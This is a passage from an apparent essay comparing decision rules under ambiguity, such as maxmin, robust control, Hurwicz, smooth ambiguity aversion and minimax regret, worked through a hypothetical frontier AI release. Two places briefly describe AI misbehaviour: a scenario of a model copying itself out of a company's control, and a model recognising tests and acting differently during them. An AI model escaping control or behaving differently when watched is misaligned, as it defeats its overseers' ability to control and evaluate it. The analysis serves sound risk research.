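The distorted probabilities are not the developer's beliefs. At the switch from staged release to holding, the distorted *p* for staged release is about 0.027, although a Bayesian would hold at any probability above 0.006. The difference arises because V includes the penalty. Staged release has an expected payoff of about −2.1 under the distorted probability, and the penalty adds about 2.1, which brings the value back to zero. Hansen and Sargent warn against treating worst-case probabilities as confident beliefs, but they think them worth serious inspection. At θ = 100, for example, the opponent raises the probability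 of the flaw under full release to 87%, and reviewers could fairly ask whether anyone doubts a figure of 0.0003 that much.

### A price or a fixed limit

Another form of robust control lets the opponent distort the model without penalty up to a fixed limit η on relative entropy. This is a maxmin rule whose set contains every distribution s with R(s‖r) ≤ η. Hansen and colleagues present it as a way to generate Gilboa and Schmeidler's set from one reference model, so that the planner needs only one number, η, to specify the set's size.

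In the release example, a limit of about 0.025 lets the opponent raise *p* from 0.0003 to 0.01, the top of the experts' range. The developer then holds, as it did under the maxmin rule. It would release in stages if the limit were between about 0.00003 and 0.012, and release fully if the limit were below that range.

With a fixed limit, the opponent can choose from the same distributions whichever option the developer picks, but with a penalty it shifts the distribution further for options with larger potential losses. At θ = 100, it raises *p* to 0.87 for full release and to only 0.0008 for staged release.

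The two forms are closely connected mathematically. The value of an option with limit η is the maximum of V(θ) − θη over θ. For staged release with a limit of 0.025, the maximum occurs at a θ of about 28, where V(θ) is 0.32 and θη is 0.72. The difference is −0.4, which is the worst case at *p* = 0.01.

A developer choosing between three fixed options can still get different answers from the penalty and constraint forms. With a penalty parameter of 28, staged release scores 0.32 and holding scores 0, so the developer releases in stages. Under the matching constraint, staged release scores −0.4, so the developer holds. Hansen and colleagues show that the two forms lead to the same choices, but their result depends on mathematical conditions that a short list of options may not satisfy. Developers would therefore have to state in a safety framework which form they used. Economists mostly use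 the penalty form because it is easier to solve.

### One family of rules

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, showed that both rules belong to a wider family. In a variational preference, the opponent pays some cost c(s) for choosing distribution *s*:

V = min over s of { Σₓ s(x)u(x) + c(s) }

If the penalty is zero for distributions inside a set and infinite for those outside it, the planner follows the maxmin rule. If the penalty is θR(s‖r), the result is the penalty form of robust control. If the penalty is infinite for every distribution except one, the planner is a Bayesian with that distribution. A developer could also choose a penalty that rises slowly for probabilities its experts take seriously and steeply for the rest.

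The wider family keeps uncertainty aversion but weakens certainty independence again. Replacing one sure payoff in a mixture with another still cannot change the order of two options, but changing the proportions of the mixture can. The size of the stakes therefore matters. Multiplying all the payoffs in the release example by ten does not change a maxmin planner's choice, but a planner with θ = 2,000 switches from full to staged release, because the change has the same effect as cutting θ to 200. A regulator therefore could not impose one θ on several companies unless they all measured payoffs on the same scale.

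Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that the penalty form is the only kind of variational preference that satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. Someone who follows it therefore cannot prefer both A to B and D to C in Ellsberg's one-urn example. They can still prefer the urn with known contents in the two-urn experiment if they treat its odds as known and do not apply the penalty to them.

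A theorem in Strzalecki's 2008 draft shows that, without bets at known odds for comparison, the penalty form is equivalent to expected utility with one probability and more risk aversion. The planner behaves like a Bayesian who has replaced each payoff *u* with −exp(−u/θ). Critics can therefore argue that a developer with a θ of 1,000 trusts its estimate of 0.0003 and is simply more afraid of large losses. Only a comparison with known odds can separate the two explanations. Strzalecki suggests offering people both of Ellsberg's urns and finding the sure sum they would accept in place of each bet. A large gap between the sums indicates a low θ.

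### When every named model may be wrong

The maxmin rule protects the developer against errors about which model in the set is right, but offers no protection if none of them is. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by combining the maxmin rule with robust control.

They call a probability model "structured" if the planner has a substantive reason for it, such as a scientific theory or a causal account of how an attack would unfold. "Unstructured" models have no such backing. The planner includes them only to represent ways in which the structured ones might be wrong. If Q is the set of structured models, the value of a decision is

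V = min over s of { Σₓ s(x)u(x) + θ × min over q in Q of R(s‖q) }

The opponent can choose any structured model without penalty, but the penalty for an unstructured model grows with its distance from the nearest structured one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around Q. The calculation is simple because the planner can apply −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)] to each structured model and keep the lowest result.

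Suppose the developer's analysts can defend values of *p* only up to 0.003. Under the maxmin rule, staged release has a worst case of 0.3 and full release has a worst case of −2, so the developer releases in stages. If the developer also suspects that all the analysts have missed something, it applies the penalty to the model with *p* = 0.003. Staged release then remains best only if θ is above about 79. Below that, the developer holds the AI model, even though staged release is better than holding for every value of *p* the analysts can defend.

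When θ is infinite, the belt disappears, leaving the maxmin rule. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore call maxmin planners neutral towards misspecification. Such planners may know their models are imperfect, but they follow the models whenever all of them agree.

Their axioms use two preference rankings. The first ranks one option above another only when that order holds under every structured model, with its allowance for error, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second determines the planner's choice. When the first does not rank an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, an axiom called caution requires the planner to choose the sure one. In the release example, the planner therefore holds the model unless the first ranking places release at least as high as holding. But this result depends on treating holding as a sure payoff of zero. If a rival might release a similar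 model, the payoff from holding is uncertain too, and the axiom no longer requires the planner to hold.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) takes the separation further. The planner still looks for the worst unstructured departure from each structured model, but can combine the results in some way other than taking the minimum. A developer could then be very worried that all its models are wrong but only slightly averse to ambiguity among them. Hansen and Sargent likewise allow separate penalties for the two concerns, and consider a single shared penalty too restrictive for many problems.

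A relative entropy penalty doesn't protect against outcomes that the reference model rules out. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives such an outcome a positive probability, so the opponent can never choose one. If the developer's model put the probability of catastrophe at exactly zero, full release would be worth 1 at every θ. The opponent can raise the probability of any outcome that the model allows. The penalty can therefore cover routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of, provided the model gives some probability to "catastrophe by any route" rather than listing only known routes.

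### Why a developer might accept the cost

Over the experts' range, holding gives up an expected payoff of at most 0.9, while full release risks an expected loss of up to 9. This asymmetry does not by itself favour a worst-case rule, since a Bayesian also counts the −999. Irreversibility is a stronger reason because it can prevent people from correcting their errors. A company that underestimates demand for a product loses some money and makes a better estimate next year, but a sufficiently large catastrophe would leave nobody able to do better next time.

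Repeated trials would not help much either. Suppose each release carried the same independent risk *p*. A hundred releases would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time if *p* were 0.0003, and 74% of the time if *p* were ten times higher, so a safe record of that length could hardly distinguish the two. Robust control suits this situation because Hansen and colleagues intend the opponent's distortions to be hard to tell from the reference model with limited data.

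*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a small example in which past results don't help predict future ones. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities before every step. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has been paying more, because past payouts are no guide to the next step. Developers of frontier models do learn something from earlier releases, and to the extent that they do, ignoring past results as this agent does would be a mistake.

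The example also shows the kind of guarantee that worst-case rules provide. A developer can state that staged release has an expected payoff of at least −0.4 for any *p* up to 0.01. A regulator can check this by calculating one number, without agreeing on how likely each value of *p* is. If the regulator thinks the range should extend to 0.02, the worst case becomes −1.4.

The penalty form gives a guarantee that weakens gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a set. Whatever the true distribution *s* is, an option's expected payoff is at least V − θR(s‖r). For staged release with θ = 100, this bound is 0.55 minus 100 times the relative entropy between the truth and the reference model. The bound is loose for large errors. At *p* = 0.01 it is about −2, while the expected payoff is −0.4. Both this guarantee and the set's take the payoffs as given and limit only the expected payoff, so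 a staged release that meets its guarantee can still end in a loss of 99.4.

Developers have little experience with such rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis ill-suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms poorly. The paper points to Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests options against many plausible futures, but calls the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". Researchers do not appear to have applied Hansen and Sargent's method to an actual model release.

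## Rules between the average and the worst case

In the release example, the maxmin rule depends only on the top of the range, while a Bayesian has to put weights on the whole range. Several other rules depend less on the top than maxmin does, and most of them don't require a full set of weights.

### Weighting the worst and best cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best results. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give the version that applies to an ambiguity set C:

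V(d) = α × (lowest expected payoff in C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff in C)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the rule is the same as maxmin. In the release example, full release has an expected payoff between −9 and 0.9, so it scores 0.9 − 9.9α. Staged release scores 0.59 − 0.99α, and holding scores 0. Full release therefore scores highest when α is below about 0.035, which means the developer puts more than 96% of the weight on the best case. Staged release scores highest from there up to about 0.60, and holding scores highest above that.

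The Hurwicz rule is attractive because a single number, α, expresses how cautious the developer wants to be. For both kinds of release, it gives the same answers as a Bayesian who puts weight α on *p* = 0.01 and the rest on *p* = 0.0001, because both do worst at *p* = 0.01. The repair tool, which costs 1 and earns 1,000 if the flaw exists, does worst at *p* = 0.0001. With α = 0.95 the tool scores about −0.4, so the developer refuses it, while the same Bayesian would value it at about 8.5. Like maxmin, the Hurwicz rule can make a developer act as if the flaw were likely in one decision and unlikely in the next.

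Hurwicz also asked why anyone should look only at the extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his answer, which starts from someone who has no idea which state of the world is likelier. This person should not care how the states are labelled, or whether two states are merged into one when each option has the same outcome in both.

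Suppose there are three states, and one option pays 0, 0 and 1 while another pays 1, 1 and 0. Each option pays the same amount in the first two states, so the person can merge those states. The options then pay 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. They differ only in how the states are labeled, so they are equally good. A prize in one state out of three is therefore as good as the same prize in two. An option that pays 0, 1 and something in between is no better than a prize of 1 in two states and no worse than a prize of 1 in one state, so its middle payoff makes no difference.

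This conclusion is hard to accept. The post points out that the conditions contradict each other if we also require people to prefer an option that is better in one state and worse in none. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, online edition 2011) presents the approach as a description of complete ignorance, but a developer with thousands of test results is not completely ignorant. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), proposed a day after the post because its author found the focus on extremes too restrictive, also gives weight to the cases in the middle.

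Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, make a similar complaint about sets of probabilities. The Hurwicz rule treats two policies as equal if they do equally well under the most optimistic model and equally badly under the most pessimistic one, even if only one of them does well under moderate models. This can't happen in the release example, because each expected payoff is a straight line in *p*, so its values at the two ends determine all the values between them. It could happen if the models also differed in something besides *p*, such as how quickly the developer would notice the flaw.

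### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the Bayesian's weights on models but add a separate attitude to ambiguity:

V(d) = Σₘ π(m) × φ( Σₓ ℓ(x | m) × U(d, x) )

The function φ turns each model's expected payoff, the inner sum, into a score, and the planner then averages the scores. If φ is a straight line, the planner is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, a model with a low expected payoff lowers the average score by more than a model with an equally high one raises it. The rule approaches maxmin as this aversion to ambiguity grows without bound.

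A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a higher *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the developer puts a weight of about 2% on *p* = 0.01 and 98% on *p* = 0.0001, which makes the average equal to the point estimate of 0.0003. The table converts each option's score into the sure payoff the developer would find equally good.

| a | Full release | Staged release | Hold | Best option |
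|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0 | Full release |
| 1 | −5.10 | 0.56 | 0 | Staged release |
| 10 | −8.61 | −0.01 | 0 | Hold |

The choice moves from full to staged release near *a* = 0.1 and from staged release to holding near *a* = 9.7. The sure payoff is −(1/a) log Σₘ π(m) exp(−a × v(m)), where v(m) is the option's expected payoff under model *m*. The penalty form of robust control uses the same formula, with θ in place of 1/a. Here the developer applies it to expected payoffs, the worst of which is −9, and not to individual outcomes, which can be as bad as −999.

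A Bayesian rule treats a developer that is sure *p* is 0.0003 the same as one that has a 2% suspicion that *p* is 0.01, because their averages are equal, and both release fully. Under the smooth rule, the first developer faces no ambiguity and releases fully whatever its *a*, while the second becomes more cautious as *a* rises. The smooth rule also represents beliefs (π) separately from attitudes to ambiguity (φ), so two people who disagree about a release can find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much ambiguity to accept.

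The economist Larry Epstein questioned that separation in 2010. He described an urn whose contents depend on a draw from a second urn of partly unknown composition. He argued that people would dislike ambiguity about both urns, that the smooth rule could not allow for this, and that φ might therefore have to change whenever people's information changed. If he were right, nobody could measure φ with simple bets and then use it for a different decision. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that Epstein's list of possible states left out what people knew about the second urn. With that information included, the rule produced the choices Epstein expected, and only π had to change when people learned more about the second urn.

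The same exchange revealed an advantage of the smooth rule over rules that use only the extremes. Suppose two urns each independently contain either 20% or 80% red balls, with equal weight on each possibility. Splitting a bet on red between the urns, instead of betting on one, doesn't change the average, the worst case or the best case, but half the time one urn has 20% red balls and the other 80%, which gives an expected return of 50%. The smooth rule with a concave φ favours the split, while maxmin and the Hurwicz rule are indifferent to it. By the same reasoning, a developer would gain by dividing its safety budget between two unproven safeguards whose faults are unrelated.

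To gain these advantages, the developer must supply weights, which it said it could not do. No evidence supports the 2% in the example, which was chosen only to make the average 0.0003. Raising it to 10% rules out full release at every *a* and moves the switch to holding from *a* = 9.7 to about 5.7. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation in preferences and study the case in which the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true model. That belief is much harder to hold about a catastrophe that nobody could observe repeatedly than about an urn from which people can draw many times.

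### Minimax regret

Savage objected to Wald's worst-case rule because it was too pessimistic, and in 1951 he suggested looking at regret instead. Dominitz and Manski define the regret of an option in a given state as the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best available option in that state. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose d to minimise: max over m in C of [ best expected payoff under m − expected payoff of d under m ]

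In the release example each option's regret is largest at one end of the range, so only the two ends need checking.

| Option | Regret at p = 0.0001 | Regret at p = 0.01 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Staged release | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hold | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The developer releases in stages. Under maxmin, the developer chose to hold because holding can never lose anything, but regret also includes the 0.9 that people would forgo if the model turned out to be safe.

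*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse maxmin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) give one such case in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses the urn's share of black balls, receiving 1 minus the square of the error. One strategy is to announce the share in the sample, and another is to move that figure a tenth of the way towards one half. Both rules favour the second strategy. They must agree here because a perfect guess earns 1 whatever the urn contains, so the lowest payoff is also the one furthest from the best. In the release example, the best attainable payoff falls from 0.9 to 0 across the range, so the rules can differ.

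According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists who study how to turn data into policy have used the minimax approach more than any other since a 2004 article by Manski, and they usually apply it to regret. Climate researchers also use minimax regret, for example in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026).

If the developer can randomise between options, it can reduce its largest regret slightly below the 0.4 of staged release alone. If it releases in stages with probability *q* and holds otherwise, its regret is 0.9 − 0.59*q* at the bottom of the range and 0.4*q* at the top. These are equal when *q* is about 0.91, and the largest regret is then about 0.36. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in decisions about whether to treat people. When the evidence leaves open which choice is better,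 randomising balances the worst regret from the two possible mistakes.

Few regulators would let a company decide by coin toss whether to risk a catastrophe. A smaller first stage could have the same effect as the coin toss if it cut both the benefit and the potential damage of staged release by 9%. The gain in this example is small enough for the developer to ignore.

### Options that nobody chooses

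An option's regret depends on the other options available, so adding an option can change the developer's choice even if the developer does not choose the new one. Suppose the developer could hold the model and build a cheaper version of the repair tool, which costs 1 and earns only 180 if the flaw exists. It does not have the staff to both build the tool and release the model. The tool's expected payoff is −1 + 180*p*, which is about −0.98 at the bottom of the range and 0.8 at the top.

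| Option | Largest regret without the tool on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9 | 9.8 |
| Staged release | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hold | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hold and build the tool | – | 1.88 |

The tool has a larger regret than holding, so the developer does not build it. But the tool is the best option at *p* = 0.01, so adding it as an option raises the regret of staged release from 0.4 to 1.2, and the developer switches from staged release to holding.

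When a rule compares options by regret, adding or removing one option can change which of the others it recommends, and most theories of rational choice forbid this. Klaus Nehring, an economist at the University of California, Davis, argues that robust choice properly depends on its context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. His argument has some merit, since a missed opportunity is a real loss only if the opportunity existed. But in regulation this dependence is a practical problem, because a company could change the recommended decision by adding or removing options that it never meant to take. A regulator using this rule would have to settle the list of options before anyone calculated the regrets.

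Minimax regret also depends on the endpoints of the range, although less than maxmin does. If the top of the range rose above 0.015, staged release would have a larger maximum regret than holding, so the developer would hold. The developer would also hold if staged release risked more than 15% of the damage of full release, instead of 10%.

Even a settled list and range may not give the developer a single answer when it bases its choice on data. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) considers a policymaker who has experimental results and assumes that the true effect elsewhere differs from them by no more than some known amount. When that amount is large compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules for turning the results into a decision achieve the lowest possible maximum regret. A developer that distrusts its tests as a guide to real use is in much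 the same position and would need a further reason to choose among those rules.

### Good enough in many futures

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose a "robust" form for decisions with poorly known odds, in which people decide what outcome would be acceptable and then choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a similar method, called robust decision making, for deep uncertainty, where people can list plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is.

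An analyst using the method first builds a computer model of the system and lists some policies. The analyst sets a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, runs the model with many combinations of values, and records how each policy performs in each run. The analyst then uses search algorithms to look for the conditions in which each policy fails. Finally, the analyst looks for failures that the first runs missed, uses them to redesign the policies, and may repeat the process.

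Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. The study used 1,611 combinations of values to represent a far larger number of possibilities, then focused on the five quantities that mattered most. It found that adding subsidies to a tax could help if energy users had different preferences, and if the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or people learned something by adopting them. A similar study of a model release could vary things that the release example holds fixed, such as how fast a developer could withdraw the model.

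Lempert and colleagues say that the method does not determine the best strategy, and that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. When they do recommend a criterion, it is usually small regret over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance on what counts as small, and in the release example the answer depends on the standard that the developer sets:

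| Standard | Full release meets it | Staged release meets it | Holding meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of at most 0.5 | up to p = 0.001 | over the whole range | from p = 0.001 |
| Expected payoff of at least 0 | up to p = 0.001 | up to p = 0.006 | over the whole range |

Staged release is the most robust option by the first standard, and holding is the most robust by the second. A developer could defend either standard, so under satisficing, the argument about caution becomes an argument about which threshold to choose.

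A further difficulty is that the "widest range" depends on how the developer measures the range. By the regret standard in the table, full release is acceptable up to *p* = 0.001 and holding is acceptable from there upwards. If the developer measures the range evenly, holding is acceptable over 91% of it and is therefore far more robust than full release. If each doubling of *p* counts equally, each option is acceptable over half the range, and they tie. Choosing a measure looks very much like putting probabilities on the range, which the method was meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the evidence may support a set of probabilities as a whole without any one of them being correct. They doubt that this reply fits the method, since its users often call the probabilities unknown, which implies that there are correct ones. The reply doesn't work for a set of possible futures, because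 exactly one of them will happen.

They are more favourable to satisficing when they compare it with counting how often each option is best. In the release example, staged release is best over 56% of the range, measured evenly, holding is best over 40%, and full release is best over the rest. If the developer listed two slightly different versions of staged release, each might be best over 28%, and holding would come first. Similar candidates can split the vote in the same way in elections where people vote for only one candidate. Approval voting lets people support every candidate they find acceptable, and satisficing likewise lets both versions of staged release pass.

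### From simulated futures to safety policies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses robust decision making to criticise developers' existing policies. Mengesha contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, which depends on accurate forecasts. Under deep uncertainty, he argues, people who plan that way either cannot agree on their assumptions or trust a plan that fails when events turn out differently. He credits current safety policies with clear internal triggers and commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But he finds that they include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. In one of his scenarios, a model copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, which leaves the danger unclear.

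Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry based on the RAND tradition of testing plans against many futures, but does not run simulations or score any release options. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

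People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could still file such plans, because a plan describes what its author would do if certain events occurred. The registry could also affect the release decision. If a well-rehearsed response halved the damage from a catastrophe, the expected payoff of staged release at *p* = 0.01 would rise from −0.4 to about 0.1, and even a maxmin developer would release in stages.

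Mengesha acknowledges that the scenario library could be too narrow or too broad, that companies might file plans they could not or would not carry out, and that regulated firms might gain influence over the choice of scenarios. Filed plans could also create false confidence. A developer that expected the plans to halve the damage because they looked good on paper could release a model it should have held.

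### What each rule chooses

The rules in the table below use the payoffs and the range from the release example. Maxmin and minimax regret need no other inputs, and they recommend different options. Weighted averaging, both forms of robust control, the Hurwicz rule and smooth ambiguity aversion can each recommend any of the three options, depending on settings that the developer has to justify.

| Rule | What the developer adds | Choice |
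|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff at the point estimate | p = 0.0003 | Full release |
| Expected payoff with weighted experts | Weight on p = 0.01, with the rest on 0.0003 | Full release below 1.5%, staged release from 1.5% to 59%, hold above |
| Wald's worst state | Nothing | Hold |
| Maxmin | Nothing | Hold |
| Robust control with a penalty | θ, around p = 0.0003 | Full release above 1,460, staged release from 22 to 1,460, hold below |
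| Robust control with a fixed limit | η, around p = 0.0003 | Full release below 0.00003, staged release from 0.00003 to 0.012, hold above |
| Maxmin with a penalty for misspecification | θ | Hold at every θ |
| Hurwicz | α, the weight on the worst case | Full release below 0.035, staged release from 0.035 to 0.60, hold above |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | a, and weights of 2% on p = 0.01 and 98% on 0.0001 | Full release below 0.1, staged release from 0.1 to 9.7, hold above |
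| Minimax regret | Nothing | Staged release |
| Minimax regret with mixing | Nothing | Staged release with 91% probability, otherwise hold |
| Robust satisficing | A standard for "good enough" | Staged release if regret must be at most 0.5, hold if the expected payoff must be at least 0 |

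## How to choose the set of plausible models

Maxmin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all take the range from 0.0001 to 0.01 as given, but someone has to choose it. Under maxmin, this choice largely determines the decision, because only the range's upper limit, P, matters. The developer holds if P is above 0.006, releases in stages if P is between about 0.00044 and 0.006, and releases fully if P is below that.

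Small changes in P near these limits can substantially reduce the expected payoff. If P is 0.0059, staged release has a worst case of 0.01 and the developer releases in stages. If P is 0.0061, the worst case is −0.01 and the developer holds. If the point estimate of 0.0003 is right, this switch to holding lowers the expected payoff by 0.57.

The range also affects which options are discarded before anyone applies a decision rule. Dominitz and Manski point out that people who consider too few possibilities discard options they should have kept. If the range stopped at 0.0004, for example, full release would be best at every value in it, so every rule that relies on the range would recommend it. People who consider too many keep options they could have discarded. Dominitz and Manski want a "realistic" set that avoids both errors, but admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".

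### Confidence sets from test results

A statistician might include every value of *p* that the data do not reject. Blesch and Eisenhauer build their ambiguity sets this way. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of failure, and none of them fails. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer rejects every *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, the upper limit of the set is

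P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Value of p to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence | Trials needed at 95% confidence if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 0.006 | 500 | 770 | 790 |
| 0.00044 | 6,700 | 10,400 | 10,700 |

The developer's choice of confidence level can change the decision. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.003 at 95% confidence, so a maxmin developer releases the model in stages. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 0.0069, and the same developer holds the model back. Blesch and Eisenhauer found little guidance in the literature on how large to make the set of plausible models.

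*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to control programs that learn by trial and error. In a simulated robot task, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that a program fails less than 5% of the time. The formula suits this task because testers can repeat the task under the same conditions as often as they like.

In the release example, *p* is the probability that the model has a flaw. Any particular model either has the flaw or does not, so the relevant trials would be releases of comparable models. Testing one frontier model 6,700 times does not provide 6,700 such trials, and no developer has a record of even 300 comparable releases.

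Repeated tests can put an upper bound on a different quantity, the rate at which one model misbehaves per task. But even a low bound may allow too much misbehavior. After 6,700 tasks without misbehavior, the rate could still be about 1 in 2,250. At that rate, a model handling a million tasks a day would misbehave about 440 times a day.

Even this limit holds only under three conditions, which Kaur (2026) lists in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Testers need enough trials, their inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and passing must be evidence of general safety, not just of having learned to pass. Tests that are variations on a few known attacks are not independent, so 300 of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent tests. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout, extra prompts add little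 information.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change people's minds. A test needs 299 clean prompts to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model that causes harm on 1% of prompts below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that. But a clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, rather than half that, by only 0.77. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Clean results on these benchmarks therefore do little to lower the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

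### Neighbourhoods around a reference model

The fixed-limit form of robust control builds the set around the reference model instead. The limit of 0.025 that lets *p* rise from 0.0003 to 0.01 comes from the formula for relative entropy:

0.01 × log(0.01/0.0003) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.9997) ≈ 0.035 − 0.010 = 0.025

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The same 0.025 nats would only allow the chance of heads on a fair coin to rise from 50% to about 61%. A limit that allows only a modest change in the probability of a common event can therefore allow a 33-fold increase in the probability of a rare one, because the formula weights the large ratio between the two probabilities by 0.01, the chance that the event occurs.

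Few people have an intuition for nats, so economists translate them into a question about data. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose that a planner should guard against models that the available data could not easily distinguish from the reference model. They measure this with the detection-error probability. An analyst gives two models equal weight, looks at a fixed amount of data and picks the model that makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the average chance of picking the wrong one:

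½ × P(choose B when A is true) + ½ × P(choose A when B is true)

QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* explains how to read the result. When the result is near 0.5, the analyst can hardly tell the models apart, so the planner's worry is difficult to dismiss. When it is small, data would easily reject the worst-case model. The lecture applies this to 235 quarters of American economic data.

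Suppose *p* is 0.0003 in model A and 0.01 in model B, and the analyst has data from a number of comparable releases. With the numbers in the table, the analyst should choose B if any of those releases reveals a flaw, and A otherwise.

| Comparable releases | Wrongly chooses 0.01 | Wrongly chooses 0.0003 | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 90% | 45% |
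| 100 | 3% | 37% | 20% |
| 300 | 9% | 5% | 7% |

After ten releases, the analyst would still pick the wrong model almost half the time, so 0.01 belongs in the set, as do much higher values. If the developer has 20 comparable releases and includes every model with a detection-error probability of at least 20%, its set extends to about 0.045. It would need about 175 releases to lower the upper limit to 0.006. Detection-error probabilities are useful in macroeconomics because long records rule out large errors, but a developer with so few comparable releases can use them to rule out very little.

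Anderson and colleagues describe their test as deliberately too simple, since it compares only two models, gives them equal weight and treats both mistakes as equally bad. In the release example, however, a developer that fully releases the model because it mistakes 0.01 for 0.0003 has an expected loss of 9, while one that holds because of the opposite mistake gives up only 0.7. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* links the size of the set to separate probabilities for the two kinds of error. A developer could use this to require a very low chance of missing a dangerous model, but that would make the set even larger.

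The developer also has to choose how to measure distance. Hansen and Sargent note that the axioms behind variational preferences do not determine the cost of moving away from the reference model, and they list alternatives to relative entropy. One of them squares the ratio of the new probability to the old:

Σₓ r(x) × ½ × [ (s(x)/r(x))² − 1 ]

The two measures give nearly the same value for small changes, but the squared one gives a much larger value when the probability of a rare event rises a lot. With a limit of 0.025 on the squared measure, *p* can rise only to about 0.0042, so a maxmin developer releases in stages. With the same limit on relative entropy, *p* can reach 0.01, and the developer holds.

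Watson and Holmes describe a neighbourhood that is easier to explain to outsiders. The planner assumes that the reference model is right with probability 1 − ε and that some other distribution is right with probability ε. If the other distribution could make the flaw certain, the upper limit on *p* is 0.0003 × (1 − ε) + ε, and the developer holds if it sees more than a 0.57% chance that its reference model is wrong. Statisticians usually restrict the other distribution to keep the set from getting too large. If the other distribution can put *p* no higher than 10%, a 1% chance of error gives an upper limit of 0.0013 and the developer releases in stages, but it then has to justify the choice of 10%.

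### The spread of expert opinion

A developer without a useful record can ask experts. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which experts and forecasters disagreed so much about extreme risks from AI that the 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th. The paper also cites evidence that roughly half of top AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. MIT's Delphi survey is more recent, but its panel-wide figures do not show how much individual experts disagree.

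The range between the 25th and 75th percentiles excludes half the people asked. If the range in the release example were the middle half of expert opinion, a quarter of the experts would put *p* above 0.01. If the logarithms of their estimates were also normally distributed, the middle 90% of estimates would run from about 4 in a million to 27%. A maxmin developer could then release in stages only if it excluded the highest 30% of estimates, and could release fully only if it excluded nearly 60%.

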